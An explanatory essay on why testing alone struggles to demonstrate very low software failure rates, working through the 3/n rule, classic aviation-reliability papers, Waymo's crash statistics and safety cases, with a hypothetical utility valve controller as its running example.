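Suppose a utility requires a controller that misjudges at most one pressure drop in 10,000, and two suppliers say they can provide one. The first supplier's controller meets the requirement, but the second's misjudges one drop in 200. If each is tested on 100 drops, there is about a 60 per cent chance that neither makes a mistake. In that case, the utility needs a better way to tell them apart, or its requirement won't keep the worse controller off the network.

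A claim of dependability must be explicit to be useful, according to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). It also needs enough evidence to support it, and the amount is easy to calculate for the simplest kind of test.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials, set this chance to 5 per cent:

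(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, a run of n trials without a failure would occur less than one time in 20. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the bound is 1 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but those trials can't show it. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

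The Princeton study's airline test gave each agent 130 runs, made up of five attempts at each of 26 tasks. If all the runs were independent, an agent with no failures would have an upper bound of 3/130, or 2.3 per cent, on its failure rate. If an agent always gets the same result on the same task, there are only 26 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 11 per cent.

Far stricter requirements are common in aviation. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical systems in civil aircraft. By the same rule, showing that a system meets this limit takes three billion failure-free hours, or over 340,000 years for a single system. The limit is not excessive, since 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure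 over 30 years of flying.

Cars need less testing, but still a great deal. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles of driving in the United States. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common, so 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

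### Three ways round the problem

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing can establish failure rates below one per 10 million hours, which they called ultrareliability. They considered several ways to shorten the testing.

One way to shorten a reliability test is to run many copies of the system at once. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, even 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Butler and Finelli noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

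Engineers can also fix each bug they find and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence.

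The third approach is to have three teams write separate versions and take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate more than 300-fold. Experiments can therefore show that versions fail together too often, as Knight and Leveson's did, but cannot confirm independence at the level an aircraft needs.

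Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that make few decisions and can be tested quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the aviation target takes about 1.3 years. The valve controller might qualify, since a test could replay a recorded pressure drop in moments. But testing would require over 400 million different drops, and someone would have to know the right decision for each.

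### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how confident an observer should be after a clean test. For an observer with no prior opinion, they calculated the chance that a system will run for another s hours without failure, after t hours without one, as

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000. An observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours to give even odds on a billion more.

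A good reason to trust the system before testing it would shorten the test, but such reasons are hard to find. Suppose a company has used the same methods on ten projects and all ten products were reliable enough. On Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion of the methods should put the chance that the next product is good enough at 11/12, or about 92 per cent. If that product is a flight controller, there is still an 8 per cent chance that it is substandard, and the company would also have to show that the first ten products were good enough.

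Debugging also brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

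These arguments do not rule out measuring software reliability altogether. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In their own later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set any universal numerical limit. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence engineers can practically collect.

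### Evidence from large fleets

Google had 55 self-driving cars when Kalra and Paddock did their calculation. Its sister company Waymo now runs about 4,000, and by the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The table compares their crashes with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions.

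| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human crash rates it compares against come from police reports and traffic volumes in the same areas, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The comparison uses methods from Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Waymo raises the human injury crash rate because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. The comparison does not adjust for the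 time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, supports the main result. It examined 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. In Austin their crash rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and they kept only 22 per cent of the 736 they reviewed.

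The study also relied on mileage figures from Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report crashes to the federal government but not miles driven, and that Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that IIHS president David Harkey said current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. In the same article, Philip Koopman warns that safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

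Other critics quoted by Infobae object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Emergency braking mainly prevents a car from running into the one in front, but Waymo's largest reductions include a 96 per cent fall in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

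Waymo's mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if nobody dies over those miles. Waymo says it does not report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At an average of 25 mph, three serious crashes in 271 million miles is about one per 3.6 million hours. Butler and Finelli would call this moderate reliability, and the aviation limit is about 280 times stricter. Fleets can therefore provide strong evidence about failures that are common enough to count, but most of that evidence arrives after the system is in use.

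### When the record no longer applies

The 3/n rule assumes that every trial tests the same system and that the test conditions match those in use. An update breaks the first assumption. A fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failures.

Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software, because dividing the miles between versions would make the results less precise. Its fleet added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. If Waymo changed the software every month, each version would cover about 17 million miles. Even if a version had no serious crashes over that distance, the data would show only that its serious crash rate was below 0.18 per million miles, barely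 under the human rate of 0.21. A valve controller that learns from every report has an even shorter record for each version, because each report may produce a new one.

A change in conditions can also make a good record misleading. Suppose the controller judges 3,000 pressure drops correctly, 30 of them on frosty nights. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.1 per cent, but for frosty nights alone it is about 10 per cent. If a fifth of next year's drops come on frosty nights, the bound on the overall rate rises to about 2 per cent, although the controller hasn't changed. Waymo's record has a similar limitation because it comes from cities with little snow.

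Random trials are even weaker evidence that a controller will withstand an attacker. Suppose the controller fails on one unusual pattern of readings that occurs by chance once in 10 million drops. It would probably pass 3 million random trials, which would put the upper bound on its failure rate at one in a million drops. But an attacker who discovers the pattern and can reproduce it can make the controller fail every time. The utility could hire people to look for such patterns first, but if they find none, other people or a longer search might still find one.

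### What can replace trials

Engineers can sometimes prove that a small program meets its specification for every possible input. Such a proof can replace trials if the specification describes the real world correctly. The proof for the hospital's tank monitor, for example, depended on an accurate gauge. Proof suits small components better than the learned model, since nobody can specify exactly which pressure readings mean a burst. Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

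Simulation can provide millions of trials cheaply, including frosts and faults that are rare in service. The results are reliable only if the simulator reproduces the situations that matter and the test oracle, the program or person marking each answer right or wrong, is correct. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when put in place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when put in place of the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that human drivers cause, but it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only a self-driving car would cause.

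Another option is to release the system gradually and expand only if it performs well. This assumes that early performance predicts performance at the next stage, and that any failures will be noticed while they are still few and tolerable. Littlewood and Strigini's formula suggests how fast to expand. After 1,900 decisions without failure, an observer with no other evidence should expect a 95 per cent chance of another 100 without failure, but only an even chance of another 1,900. Early release could save lives if it helps the technology improve sooner, but RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that a crash by an immature system could cause a backlash that stops the industry.

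A safety case is a written argument, based on several kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo prepares one before its cars drive without a human driver, and later checks it against its crash statistics. The argument might combine proofs about small components with simulations, road tests and the record of earlier versions. It assumes that nothing important is missing and that the pieces of evidence do not share a flaw. If the valve controller's simulator, test set and trial all use western records, for instance, their agreement is weak evidence of how the controller will perform in the eastern district.

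Doubts about the argument can matter more than the failure rate it claims. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that a safety case is sound, and that if it is sound the system fails once in 10,000 demands. If the system might always fail when the argument is wrong, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1 per cent, roughly 100 times the claimed rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue for treating this kind of confidence formally. They expect expert judgement to remain part of safety cases because much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining evidence would support somewhat stronger claims, but not ultra-high reliability.

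### Asking less of the software

Designers can also build a system so that it does not depend on extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that do not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the plant's protection.

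Suppose the hospital can accept losing its water in at most one burst in a million. Showing this by testing the whole system would take 3 million trials without a failure. If the controller and a mechanical float valve on the hospital's emergency supply fail independently, the utility only needs to show that each fails at most once in 1,000 bursts, which takes 3,000 such trials each. But as Butler and Finelli showed for software versions, confirming independence by testing would take about as many trials as testing the whole system. The utility would have to use the design to argue that the failures are independent, for example by showing that the float valve uses no software, electricity or pressure gauge that the controller also needs.
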